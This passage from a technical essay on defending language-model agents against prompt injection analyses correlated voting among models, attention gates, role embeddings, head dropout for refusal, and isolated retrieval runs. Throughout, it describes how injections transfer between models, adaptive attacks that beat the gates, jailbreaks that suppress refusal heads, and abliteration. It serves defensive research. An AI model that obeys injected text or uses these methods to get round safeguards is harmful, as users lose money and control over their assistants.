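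If more accurate models tend to share more of their errors, improving the models won't by itself make voting safer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote gave no way to identify which one.

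Statisticians can express this overlap as an effective number of votes. Suppose $k$ models have errors with the same variance $v$, and every pair of models has an error correlation of $r$. The variance of their average error is $v[1+(k-1)r]/k$. For $n$ independent models it would be $v/n$. Setting the two equal gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

If $r = 0$, the $k$ votes count as $k$, and if $r = 1$, they count as one. For any positive $r$, the effective number of votes cannot exceed $1/r$, however many models vote.

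Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven model families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. With an average correlation of 0.39, the nine models provided about 2.2 effective votes, and adding more similar models could not raise that above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Independent models with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94% by majority vote.

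Choosing models from different companies hardly helped. The most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation. Some of the overlap could come from ambiguous questions on which people disagree too, but the effective number rose only to about 2.7 even on items where at least 80% of the people had agreed.

Other tasks give similar results. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product descriptions, and *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) used five models to classify software. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of three models. It reports only correlations, so the effective number in the last row follows from the formula:

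| Study | Voters | Average correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* | 5 | 0.52 | 1.6 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |

A vote can still help when the effective number is low, and the panel in *SynthAVE* did better than any of its members. *SynthAVE* reports an average correlation of 0.53 between voters from the same model family, compared with 0.34 across families. Routes inside one model share even more than two models from the same family do, so their errors may well be more strongly correlated. None of these studies directly measured the correlation between routes inside one model, and none involved an attacker.

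### Attacks that transfer

Two models might make the same mistakes on ordinary questions and still be vulnerable to different attacks. In the injection competition, many attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models, but the overlap depended on which model the attack had beaten first. Dziemian and colleagues found that none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

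*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) shows the same asymmetry. Injections that worked on GPT-5 also worked on other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with only 39.1% for those that worked on the weaker DeepSeek-R1. An attacker can therefore develop injections against the strongest model and expect many of them to work on weaker ones.

This matters for any system in which several models vote. Suppose an assistant sends money only if at least two of three models approve, and an attacker has a text that fools one of them, Claude Opus 4.5. The attacker then needs to fool only one of the other two. If the text fools each of the other two 60% of the time, the attack succeeds at least 60% of the time, and 84% of the time if their failures are independent.

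Transfer isn't automatic, though. *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* (2025) tested a common method that optimizes the attack text using one model's internal calculations. The method's success rate fell from 58.6% to 5.55% when the researchers used the text against Llama 3.1. The success rate of their own method, designed for transfer, fell from 71.6% to 44.4%. So low transfer in a test may mean only that the attacker wasn't trying to beat both models.

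### Estimating the effective number of routes

Researchers could apply the same formula to routes inside one model. They would divide the attention heads into $k$ groups and run the model on several hundred emails containing injections. For each email, they would use direct logit attribution to check whether each group pushes toward the user's instruction or the attacker's, and count a push toward the attacker's as an error. The average correlation between the groups' errors would then give the effective number of independent routes. With 32 groups and an average correlation of 0.4, that number would be about 2.4. The pushes also differ in size, so the researchers would have to record their strength as well as their direction.

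The formula can make a vote look safer than it is. In the example with the 2% common cause, the correlation between any two routes is about 0.18. Five routes then have an effective number of 2.9, which approaches 5.4 as more routes are added. But even with unlimited routes the vote would be wrong 2% of the time, while a vote of five independent routes would be wrong only 0.86% of the time. The formula describes how much an average varies and doesn't measure how often most of the routes fail together. A report that gives the effective number should therefore also give the measured failure rate of the whole vote.

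Both figures also depend on which emails the researchers use, and an attacker will choose the worst ones. Suppose he learns which texts trigger the common cause, so that it occurs in half of his emails instead of 2%. The correlation between routes then rises to about 0.85, and the effective number of the five routes drops from 2.9 to 1.1. An attacker who doesn't know which texts work can keep trying. If each attempt has a separate 2% chance of triggering the common cause, he has an 87% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts, even against 15 routes, compared with about 0.3% if those routes were independent.

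*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) treats the common cause as a matter of degree. In its model of correlated errors, each voter $j$ has a hidden score

$$Z_j = \sqrt{\rho}\,U + \sqrt{1-\rho}\;\xi_j,$$

where $U$ is a random factor common to all voters, $\xi_j$ is random variation specific to one voter, and $\rho$ sets how much the common factor matters. Both $U$ and $\xi_j$ follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose a voter errs when its score is above a threshold that gives it a 10% error rate, and let $\rho = 0.4$. A majority of unlimited voters then errs whenever $U$ is above about 2.03, which happens by chance 2.1% of the time.

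An attacker can look for text that raises $U$. If he raises it to 3, each voter errs with a probability of 79%. A majority vote among five voters is then wrong 93% of the time, and one among 15 is wrong more than 99% of the time. Once each voter is more likely than not to be wrong, adding voters makes the attack more reliable.

An estimate for a language model would therefore need attacks optimized against all the routes together. Attacking one group of heads at a time could repeat the mistake made with the image classifiers, whose layers looked independent until someone attacked their combined prediction. Designers could also try to remove the common cause by keeping the same hostile text from reaching every route, for instance by processing separate documents in separate runs.

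## Changing the model so that clean routes survive

A single hostile sentence can make many routes fail together because they all take the same text as input. Designers can change the model to restrict what the attacker's text reaches, for example with attention gates or role embeddings. They can also try to give the user's instruction more routes by training the model with attention heads randomly removed.

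### Attention gates

*Heads of Security* restricts access head by head. The software that runs the model labels each token as trusted, untrusted or template. The company's instructions, the user's request and the model's own output are trusted, an email or other tool output is untrusted, and the markers between them are template tokens. Every attention head has one gate for each pair of labels, which sets how strongly positions with one label can read positions with the other. If a head at position $n$ gives token $j$ a score of $s_j$, the gated attention weight is

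$$\tilde{a}_{nj} = \frac{\sigma(g_{c_n c_j})\,e^{s_j}}{\sum_{i \le n} \sigma(g_{c_n c_i})\,e^{s_i}}, \qquad \sigma(g) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g}},$$

where $c_j$ is the label of token $j$ and each $g$ is a learned number. The gate $\sigma(g)$ always lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose a head gives the user's request a score of 2 and an injected instruction a score of 3. Without gates, the injection gets $e^3/(e^2+e^3)$, or 73%, of the head's attention. If the gate for trusted text is close to 1 and the gate for untrusted text is 0.1, the injection's share falls to $0.1e^3/(e^2+0.1e^3)$, or about 21%. When all the text in an input has the same label, the gates are equal and cancel out, so the model handles that input exactly as it did before.

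Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers of 64 heads, and each head has nine gates, for a total of 46,080 trained numbers. Everything else in the model stays frozen. Each training example contains a user's instruction and an injected one, and training adjusts the gates to make a response that follows the user more likely than one that follows the injection. SecAlign, the main rival defense, uses the same kind of examples but trains 349 million numbers.

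The gates weaken the attacker's routes but don't make any state clean. In the earlier example with ten tokens and 32 layers, the attacker could still influence the same 195 of 330 states because no gate closes completely. A gate of 0.1 is equivalent to subtracting 2.3 from the injection's score, so text that raises the score from 3 to 5.3 would restore the injection's 73% share.

The labels also stay fixed as contamination spreads to other tokens. A marker that closes the email may carry the injected instruction, but attention heads still read it through the gate for template text. If the model repeats the attacker's sentence in its own reasoning, the copy is labeled as trusted, so the gate for untrusted text does not apply to it.

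### Attacks on gated models

The main test used RL-Hammer, a method that trains a small language model to write injections by rewarding it when they succeed against a chosen target. The researchers trained attackers against several versions of the open model GPT-OSS-20B and against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. They then tried each attacker on 100 new cases, with these average success rates:

| Model the attacker trained against | No defense | SecAlign | Gates |
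|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 95% | 27% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B with SecAlign | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-20B with gates | 89% | 46% | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 87% | 31% | 2% |

On GPT-OSS, the best attacker succeeded 97% of the time without a defense, 85% with SecAlign and 10% with gates. On Llama 3.3 70B, the corresponding rates were 99%, 82% and 1%. Fixed injections from the same benchmark never worked on any of the three GPT-OSS versions in this setting, so a static test would have shown no difference between them.

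A determined attacker could probably succeed more often than the measured 10%. The attacker trained directly against the gates succeeded in only 3.2% of its training attempts, so it had few rewards to learn from. The strongest attack on the gated model came from an attacker trained against SecAlign. The rates also come from runs in which GPT-OSS used a medium amount of reasoning. When it used little, attacks on the gated model succeeded up to 36% of the time.

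An attacker who can see the model's internal numbers does much better. The researchers had an AI model write 50 versions of an attack aimed specifically at the gates. The best version searches for a string of 120 tokens to append to each injection. It needed about three times as much computation to succeed in half the cases against the gates as it did against SecAlign or the undefended model. When it used all the computation allowed on one benchmark, it succeeded in 90% of cases against the gates, 95% against the undefended model and 100% against SecAlign.

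The same attack takes far more compute on Llama 3.3 70B, so the researchers ran it on only 20 cases. It succeeded in 12 without a defense, 6 with SecAlign and 7 with gates. This suggests that both defenses help, but it can't show which is better.

### The cost of restricting access

Adding gates to Llama 3.3 70B reduced the share of ordinary tasks it completed in AgentDyn, a benchmark of shopping, programming and everyday jobs, from 33.7% to 18.3%. With SecAlign, the model completed 41.7%. In AgentDojo, however, the gated model completed slightly more tasks than the original. The drop in AgentDyn may have occurred because some jobs require the assistant to follow instructions it finds in outside text, such as the steps for installing a program. A gate can't distinguish those instructions from an attacker's, since both have the same label.

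SecAlign has different drawbacks. It scored 28.4% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, when the prompt contained five worked examples before the real question. The original model scored 82.8% and the gated one 82.4%. SecAlign often answered one of the examples instead. In one conversation, the user asked about Thai food and then asked how to make chocolate chip cookies, and the model answered the second request with a recipe for pad thai. When the user next asked why it is a bad idea to give a mouse a cookie, the model wrote about pad thai again.

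The gates largely avoid this problem because they have little effect when everything in the prompt is trusted. SecAlign changes the model for every input, and its training examples contained only single exchanges. More varied training might fix that.

A defense can also look safer than it is when the model fails to finish its task. SecAlign's own evaluation reports a 0.5% attack success rate on the benchmark used for RL-Hammer. When the researchers reproduced that setup on 100 cases, 90% to 95% of SecAlign's replies weren't valid actions, and the scoring counted these as resisted attacks.

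### Heads that turn toward untrusted text

Most heads learned to give untrusted text less attention relative to trusted text, but a minority learned to give it more. To find out why, the researchers switched off the gates on one group of heads at a time. They gave GPT-OSS-20B emails that contained injections and measured how often it warned the user:

| Active gates | Warned the user |
|---|---:|
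| None | 11.0% |
| Only those that turn away from untrusted text | 3.6% |
| Only those that turn toward it | 28.2% |
| All | 3.1% |

Heads that attend more to the untrusted text can evidently help the model recognize an injection. But with all the gates on, the other heads cancel this benefit, and the model warns the user less often than it did without any defense. If an assistant ignores the instruction in the invoice without mentioning it, the 900 dollars are safe, but the user doesn't find out that someone tried to steal them. All four versions of the model obeyed fewer than 1% of the injections, so we can't tell from this test whether the heads that attend more to untrusted text also make the model safer.

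A second experiment tested whether each head needs its own gates. The researchers replaced the learned gates in GPT-OSS-20B with one fixed reduction for every head. When the reduction cut the relative weight of untrusted text to about 24% of normal, the model completed 60.8% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, but 11.1% of attacks succeeded. Cutting the weight to about 9% lowered attack success to 1.5% and task completion to 50.8%. With learned gates, the model completed 59.6% of tasks and 1.1% of attacks succeeded.

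The model can therefore still do its job when some heads lose much of their access to untrusted text, as long as other heads keep theirs. This is good evidence that reading an email and obeying it depend on partly different heads. It doesn't show how many heads are in either group, and a head that helps with one email may do harm with another.

The method also needs ordinary attention, where every token has an explicit weight that a gate can reduce. Most layers of a model such as Qwen3.5-27B don't use ordinary attention, so they would need a different kind of gate.

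### Marking text with its source

Role embeddings mark the source of each token before the first layer, so the same word starts as a different vector depending on where it came from. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) proposed adding a learned vector for the token's role,

$$x = e_{\text{token}} + b_{\text{role}},$$

with up to four roles that correspond to levels of authority. The software assigns the role according to where the text came from, so an attacker can't change it by copying the markers that surround the user's text.

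Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, use a rotation instead of an added vector. They leave the vectors for instructions alone and turn the vectors for data, such as emails, by 90 degrees. To do this, they take the numbers in pairs, swap each pair and reverse one sign:

$$(a, b) \mapsto (-b, a).$$

For example, a 90-degree rotation turns (3, 1) into (−1, 3). The rotation adds no trained parameters, but the rest of the model needs further training to learn what the rotated vectors mean.

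Zverev and colleagues compared ASIDE with added role vectors on six models. They fine-tuned each model on ordinary instructions, without any examples of attacks, and then placed an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of a prompt. A model scores well if it follows the unrelated instruction when it is in the instruction part and ignores it when it is in the data part. ASIDE raised this score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points over ordinary models with clear markers around the data. Added role vectors brought no consistent improvement. In Qwen3 8B they lowered the score from 45.3% to 34.7%, while ASIDE raised it to 71.4%.

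On four sets of indirect injections, ASIDE lowered the average attack success rate from 14.7% to 4.9%, 15.3% to 8.8%, 45.6% to 28.1%, and 45% to 36%. The results varied widely between models. On the third set, the rate fell from 33.4% to 9.6% for Mistral 7B but barely changed for Llama 2 7B. All of these attacks were fixed, and none was designed to beat the rotation.

The rotation probably works better because it is harder for the model to lose. Zverev and colleagues trained linear probes to tell instructions from data at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The probes were perfectly accurate at the start of the model with both added role vectors and ASIDE's rotation. In later layers, accuracy with role vectors fell to about the level of an ordinary model, while accuracy with ASIDE stayed higher.

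Algebra suggests one reason a rotation may separate instructions from data more reliably than an added role vector. If a head reads a token through a matrix $W$, adding a role vector $b$ changes the result from $Wx$ to $Wx + Wb$, so any head for which $Wb = 0$ treats instructions and data identically. For a rotation $R$ to have no effect, the head would have to satisfy $WRx = Wx$ for every $x$, which means $W(R - I) = 0$. A 90-degree rotation moves every nonzero vector, so $R - I$ has an inverse and the only solution is $W = 0$. The rotation therefore changes the result for at least some inputs in every working head in the first layer. Later layers read mixtures of many tokens, so the algebra doesn't guarantee that the distinction survives there.

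Zverev and colleagues also showed that the model uses the mark. When they replaced the rotated vectors for the words of an injected instruction with the normal ones and changed nothing else, the model followed the instruction almost twice as often.

ASIDE did much worse in a later test on agents. *Heads of Security*, which shares three authors with the ASIDE paper, adapted the method to GPT-OSS-20B and tried several kinds of training data and fine-tuning. The chosen version resisted misplaced instructions well, but it completed only 9 of 95 ordinary AgentDojo tasks, compared with 60 for the original model. In 79 of the tasks, it never managed to use a tool. No attack on its AgentDojo tasks succeeded, but those attacks also depend on the model being able to call tools, for example to send money. Zverev and colleagues designed and tested ASIDE for single exchanges, and different training might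 preserve tool use. Until someone shows that, ASIDE's results on short prompts are weak evidence that it can protect an assistant that handles email.

Both kinds of embedding give the model a more reliable way to tell the user's instruction from other text, but the model still has to learn to act on that distinction. Neither kind adds a route for the user's instruction or removes one available to the attacker.

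### Is perfect prevention impossible?

Pant and colleagues argue that a model with shared embeddings can never prevent injection perfectly, and that enforced separation is the way out. They require that outputs which control actions, such as a refusal or a permission to use a tool, depend only on what untrusted text means and never on how someone encodes it. If $s$ is the trusted instruction and $Y_{\text{ctrl}}$ stands for the control outputs, then any two untrusted texts $u$ and $u'$ with the same meaning must satisfy

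$$Y_{\text{ctrl}}(s, u) = Y_{\text{ctrl}}(s, u').$$

The argument has three premises. First, untrusted text enters the computation of the control outputs. Second, the model can't perfectly separate trusted from untrusted text, because both pass through the same representations. Third, the model has learned to treat equivalent texts alike from a finite number of examples, but a text can be reworded or encoded in endlessly many ways. Pant and colleagues conclude that no defense inside the shared computation can guarantee that the equation holds for every input.

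This property is different from resistance to prompt injection. An assistant satisfies the equation if it sends the 900 dollars whether the instruction in the invoice is written in English, in French or as an encoded string, because its action depends only on what the attacker's text means. Another assistant might never obey a stranger, yet violate the equation by refusing its user's dangerous request in plain English and accepting the same request in code. So a proof that no model can satisfy the equation would not settle whether a model could resist every injection.

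The first premise holds for any assistant that reads the email, but the second is less secure. Pant and colleagues express it with the total variation distance $\mathrm{TV}$, which is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce the same distribution of internal states and 1 if the two distributions never overlap. When both sources are equally likely, the best possible classifier makes errors at a rate of

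$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \mathrm{TV}).$$

A distance of 0.98, for example, gives an error rate of 1%. At the input, the distributions must overlap because both kinds of text use many of the same words. In later layers, a word's state also reflects the text around it, and there Pant and colleagues assume some overlap. They reason that completely separate states would prevent the model from processing a user's text in the same space as its instructions. But each state is a vector of thousands of numbers, and the two sets of states can differ reliably in one number while overlapping in all the others.

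Their measurements don't settle the matter. They compared the average internal states of 300 instruction texts and 300 user texts in Llama 3.1 8B, using maximum mean discrepancy. This statistic rose from 0.61 at the input to 0.91 at layer 8 and fell to 0.76 at layer 31, so the model separates the two kinds of text most strongly in its early middle layers. But the statistic measures how far apart two distributions are, and distributions can be close together without overlapping. Zverev and colleagues' probes could reliably, though not perfectly, tell instructions from data in an ordinary model after several layers.

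The third premise is true of learning from examples, but a designer might still be able to prove from a model's finished weights that certain changes to the input can't alter a certain decision. For example, a model whose weights make it refuse every request trivially satisfies the equation for all inputs. That model would be useless, but it shows that shared embeddings alone don't rule out such a guarantee.

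Pant and colleagues name ASIDE as an early example of the separation they call for, since an attacker can't forge the rotation. But ASIDE addresses only the second premise. The email still enters the computation of the answer, and the model still learns from a finite set of examples what to do with rotated text. A model can encode that a sentence came from a stranger and still obey it. Pant and colleagues' standard also requires the mark to persist unchanged through every layer, whereas ASIDE sets only the starting vectors. Attention gates apply their labels in every layer, but they reduce the flow of untrusted text rather than block it.

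The argument doesn't apply to a strict barrier. Suppose the part of the model that decides whether the assistant may send money can't read the email. Nothing in the email can then change that decision. This works well if the user asked only for a summary. But one AgentDojo task asks the assistant to pay a bill stored in a file, and only the file contains the amount and the account number. The barrier can block any payment the user didn't request, but it can't guarantee that a requested payment goes to the right account.

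### Spreading a behavior over more heads

Researchers have tried to add routes mainly for a different behavior, the refusal of harmful requests. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024) looked for the heads responsible by removing heads and measuring how often the model then complied. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, ranked heads by how strongly they write along the refusal direction $r$, which is the difference between a model's average internal states on harmful and harmless prompts. If a head writes the vector $o$ at the last position, its score is

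$$\frac{|o \cdot r|}{\|r\|}.$$

Removing the highest-scoring attention heads, a small share of the total, made four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters much more likely to comply. After losing 50 of its 1,024 heads, Llama 3 8B gave detailed answers to requests it had previously refused. In Llama 2, the same few heads scored highly on all 50 test prompts. Jailbreaks lowered the combined scores of the top eight heads, which suggests that jailbreaks work partly by suppressing these heads.

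The earlier study found the heads mainly in early layers, while Huang and colleagues found them in the middle and later layers. The result evidently depends on the method, so 50 isn't a firm count of the heads needed for refusal.

Huang and colleagues then tried to spread refusal over more heads using dropout. They fine-tuned each model on 256 harmful requests paired with the model's own responses. At each training step, every head had a 50% chance of dropping out, and they doubled the outputs of the remaining heads to keep the average the same. Any particular four heads are all missing in one step out of 16, so the model can't rely on them alone. The training also included harmless requests, without dropout, to preserve other abilities.

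Afterward, removing the top heads made the models comply much more gradually. Jailbreaks also became far less successful. Here are the shares of harmful replies before and after the training under three of the four attacks:

| Model | AutoDAN-HGA | SI-GCG | Adaptive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 | 71% → 0% | 80% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Llama 3 | 100% → 1.3% | 74% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Qwen | 100% → 2% | 81% → 0% | 100% → 2% |
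| Qwen 2 | 100% → 21% | 75% → 8% | 100% → 4% |

The models didn't become noticeably more likely to refuse harmless requests, and their scores on ordinary benchmarks changed little. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of dropout, because Huang and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models with the originals, not with models that had the same extra training without dropout. Some of the improvement may come from the additional practice at refusing. The attacks, including the one called Adaptive, predate this defense.

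Even if dropout accounts for the whole effect, spreading a behavior across more heads helps more against an attacker who silences heads than against one who reverses their contributions. Suppose ten heads each contribute 1 toward refusing, for a total of 10. If a jailbreak silences five of them, the total falls to 5. If 100 heads contribute 0.1 each instead, silencing five lowers the total only to 9.5.

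Now suppose the attacker captures five heads and makes each of them push 2 in the other direction. Their combined push of −10 outweighs the remaining 5 in the first model and the remaining 9.5 in the second. More generally, if the total push is $S$ and the behavior is spread evenly over $n$ heads, the model withstands $t$ captured heads only if

$$S\left(1 - \frac{t}{n}\right) > tB,$$

where $B$ is the most that each captured head can push the other way. As $n$ grows, the left side approaches $S$ and never exceeds it. This is the earlier condition for captured routes with the total push held fixed. To protect against captured heads, training would have to increase the total push or limit $B$, not just divide the same push among more heads.

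The extra heads may also share a weakness. Pant and colleagues describe abliteration, which removes the refusal direction from a model's weights and greatly reduces its refusals. If all the heads express refusal by writing along roughly the same direction, anything that cancels this direction defeats all of them, however many there are. An attacker may be able to do this without editing any weights, by finding text that makes other components write in the opposite direction.

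Applying dropout during refusal training also may not protect an assistant from harmless-looking injections, such as the one about logging a blood pressure reading, because they contain nothing harmful to refuse. To add routes for the user's instruction, designers would have to apply dropout while training the model to follow the user when injected text is present, and then test the model with adaptive attacks.

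### Robust ways of combining heads

Another option is to change how the model adds up its routes' outputs, so that a few extreme contributions can't decide the total. A transformer could drop the extreme values among its heads' outputs, as the trimmed mean does in distributed training. But a transformer's heads do different jobs. If one head carries the account number the user asked for and nine others contribute nothing, the trimmed mean discards the account number. The rule works only if several heads carry the same information, so the designer would have to build in redundancy first.

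A robust rule could also work inside a single head. Normally, a head takes a weighted average of what it reads. Suppose the user's text has a value of +1 and the injection a value of −10. After the gate in the first example, the injection has 21% of the attention, and the average is

$$0.79 \times 1 + 0.21 \times (-10) \approx -1.3.$$

The injection still determines the sign, even though the gate has removed most of its weight. A weighted median, which picks the value at the halfway point of the total weight, would give +1 with the gate. Without the gate, the injection has 73% of the attention and the median is −10, which is worse than the average of about −7. The median would protect a head until the attacker got more than half of its attention, after which the attacker would control the result completely.

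Taking the median would also make the assistant worse at reading, because an email often gets less than half of a head's attention and would then have no effect on the median. A designer might use this rule only in heads that mainly follow instructions, but would first need to identify those heads.

### Monotone feed-forward layers

Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026), in *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*, restrict the feed-forward layers and leave attention alone. A function is monotone if raising an input never lowers an output. They choose a fixed set of directions in the residual stream to represent features of the text. If $s$ is the list of a state's values along these directions, each feed-forward layer changes it to

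$$T(s) = s + g(s),$$

where $g$ is a small neural network whose weights are never negative. Strengthening one feature can therefore never weaken another within that layer. The hope is that attackers will have fewer opportunities to make features cancel each other in unexpected ways.

Cooper and colleagues tested this on T5-small, an older model with about 60 million parameters, which they trained to summarize news articles. The attack, HotFlip, replaced up to five tokens in each article and counted as successful if it made the result more than 10% worse. Out of 100 articles, it succeeded on 69% with the original model, 19% with the monotone model, and 63% with an ordinary model that had the same fine-tuning as the monotone one, which makes it the fairer comparison. The monotone model's summaries were only slightly worse, scoring 24.2 instead of 25.0 on a standard measure of overlap with human-written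 summaries.

The monotone model may be less robust than the improvement suggests. HotFlip uses gradients to decide which tokens to replace, and Cooper and colleagues suggest that monotone layers help by weakening these gradients. This effect, called gradient masking, also made the vote among image-classifier layers look robust. Researchers could check for it by taking the replacements that work best on the ordinary model and trying them on the monotone one. Cooper and colleagues also tried an attack that searches for harmful phrases without using gradients, but it barely affected any of the models, so it doesn't help settle the question.

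A summary that gets 10% worse is also a very different failure from an assistant that obeys a stranger. For prompt injection, monotone layers could even be a disadvantage. Suppose one feature represents a request for payment and another represents text from an unknown sender. An ordinary feed-forward layer can learn to weaken the first when the second is strong, but a monotone layer can do the equivalent only if the model instead represents the sender with a feature that is strong when the text comes from the user. Otherwise, only the attention layers can weaken the payment feature.

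Monotone layers don't limit how hard a contaminated route can push, either. If an attacker raises some of the features by an amount $\delta$ and lowers none, $g$ can't decrease, so

$$T(s + \delta) - T(s) \ge \delta.$$

Within these features, the attacker's change leaves each feed-forward layer at least as strong as it entered.

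## Splitting untrusted text across separate runs

Gates and role marks can weaken hostile text, but within a single run the text still reaches every later position. If a system instead reads ten web pages in ten separate runs of the model, each run has its own input and residual stream, and nothing computed in one run enters another. The runs are therefore strictly disjoint routes, and an attacker who controls two pages contaminates at most two of them. The number $t$, which has no clear value inside a transformer, is here the number of hostile pages.

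All ten runs use the same weights, so they may share ordinary mistakes. But an attacker can exploit a shared weakness only in runs that receive his text. The difficulty is then combining the ten outputs without letting the compromised ones determine the result.

### Isolate, then aggregate

Xiang, Wu and colleagues developed the best-known version for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model. Their method, RobustRAG, runs the model separately on each passage and then combines the answers (*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, 2024). If a passage is irrelevant, the model should answer "I don't know", and the system ignores that answer.

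Suppose the question is whether a conference will take place in Lyon, Porto or Ghent, and the system retrieves ten passages, two of them corrupted:

| Runs | Passage | Output |
|---:|---|---|
| 5 | Clean and up to date | Lyon |
| 1 | Clean but out of date | Porto |
| 2 | Clean but irrelevant | I don't know |
| 2 | Corrupted | Porto |

Lyon wins by five votes to three. To certify the answer, Xiang and colleagues look only at the clean runs and ask whether any two additional votes could change the winner. The attacker does best by voting for the runner-up, so the answer is safe if

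$$v_1 - v_2 > t,$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the clean votes for the winner and the runner-up. Here the margin is $5 - 1 = 4$, which is more than 2, so no text in the two corrupted passages can change the result. If one of the five Lyon passages had also been out of date, the margin would have been $4 - 2 = 2$. The attacker could then have forced a tie, and there would be no certificate.

Irrelevant passages don't count toward the margin. If three clean runs vote for Lyon and five other clean runs return "I don't know", Lyon is still certified against two corrupted runs, because it wins three votes to two even if both vote for the same wrong answer. This is the $2t+1$ rule for two faults, counting only the runs that vote.

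The certificate is a research measurement. A deployed system can't issue one this way because computing it requires knowing which passages are clean. Checking whether the certified answer is correct also requires the reference answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test questions the method would answer correctly whatever the attacker wrote.

### Votes in free text

Counting votes is harder when the answers are sentences, since "Lyon" and "The venue is in Lyon" should count as the same answer. RobustRAG handles this in two ways. The first extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per run, and discards keywords whose counts fall below a threshold. In a final run, the model answers the question from the remaining keywords, listed alphabetically, without any of the passages in its context.

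Suppose the threshold is three and "Lyon" appears in five clean answers, "October" in four and "Porto" in one. "Lyon" and "October" always make the list. The attacker can raise "Porto" from one to three, which puts it on the list, but can raise a new word such as "Oslo" only to two. The final run can therefore receive only two lists, one with "Porto" and one without. If it answers "Lyon" to both, the answer is certified.

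The threshold has to suit the number of corrupted passages. The default for short answers is 3 or a fifth of the runs that answered, whichever is smaller. If eight runs answer, the threshold is 1.6, so two corrupted passages could put "Oslo" on the list.

The second way combines the runs at every token by adding up the probabilities they give each possible next token. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so each corrupted run can change the gap between two tokens by at most 1 in the attacker's favor. If the clean runs give "Lyon" a total of 5.2 and "Porto" 0.9, two corrupted runs can't close the gap of 4.3. The residual stream is also a sum, but here there is a small, known limit on what each contaminated route can contribute.

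### Certified and measured accuracy

Xiang and colleagues tested 100 questions from each of several collections, with ten passages per question and usually one corrupted. RealtimeQA contains questions about recent news, and Natural Questions contains real search queries. These are the results for Llama 2 7B, with majority voting for multiple choice and keywords for short answers:

| Questions | Accuracy without defense | Accuracy with RobustRAG | Certified accuracy |
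|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Natural Questions, short answers | 57% | 56% | 31% |

With Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, certified accuracy was 69% to 71% for multiple choice. For short answers, across both ways of combining them, it was 31% to 38% on RealtimeQA and 26% to 36% on Natural Questions. The short-answer figures are lower partly because an attacker has more ways to interfere with free text. They are also worst cases. In tests with actual attacks on short answers, RobustRAG with Llama 2 was 51% to 64% accurate, and attacks succeeded at most 12% of the time.

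Certified accuracy falls as more passages are corrupted, and reaches zero when five of the ten are. *ShieldRAG* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker may be able to place enough pages to make up most of what the system retrieves. Its method searches again for evidence about each candidate answer, but it searches the same collection, so the second search can also return poisoned pages.

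Speed is a smaller problem. RobustRAG took only 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as an ordinary system because each run reads a single passage.

### Questions that need several passages

Isolation causes a more serious problem when no single passage contains the answer. Suppose the user asks who is mayor of the city hosting the conference. One passage names the city and another names its mayor, but a run given only one of them can't connect the two.

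In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared defenses on HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require combining facts. Without an attack, three models scored 71% to 76% undefended and 55% to 57% with RobustRAG. On Natural Questions, RobustRAG lowered scores by 6 to 11 percentage points. With one poisoned passage in ten, attacks on RobustRAG succeeded 19% to 40% of the time on HotpotQA and 6% to 18% on Natural Questions. Perhaps fewer clean runs could answer the HotpotQA questions, which would give the corrupted run more weight.

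The loss varies by model. In *PRA-RAG*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) also tested RobustRAG on HotpotQA without an attack. It lowered Vicuna 7B's accuracy from 55% to 44%, but Mistral 7B scored 57% with it and 55% without.

Larger groups of passages would help with such questions, but they leave fewer clean runs. If each run reads three of the ten passages, there are only four runs, and two corrupted passages can contaminate half of them. Overlapping groups don't avoid the problem. Tan and colleagues consider every possible group of $n$ passages and require more than half of the groups to be clean:

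$$\binom{K-t}{n} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{K}{n},$$

where $K$ is the number of passages. With two corrupted passages in ten, 28 of the 45 possible pairs are clean, which is enough. Of the 120 possible groups of three, only 56 are clean, which isn't.

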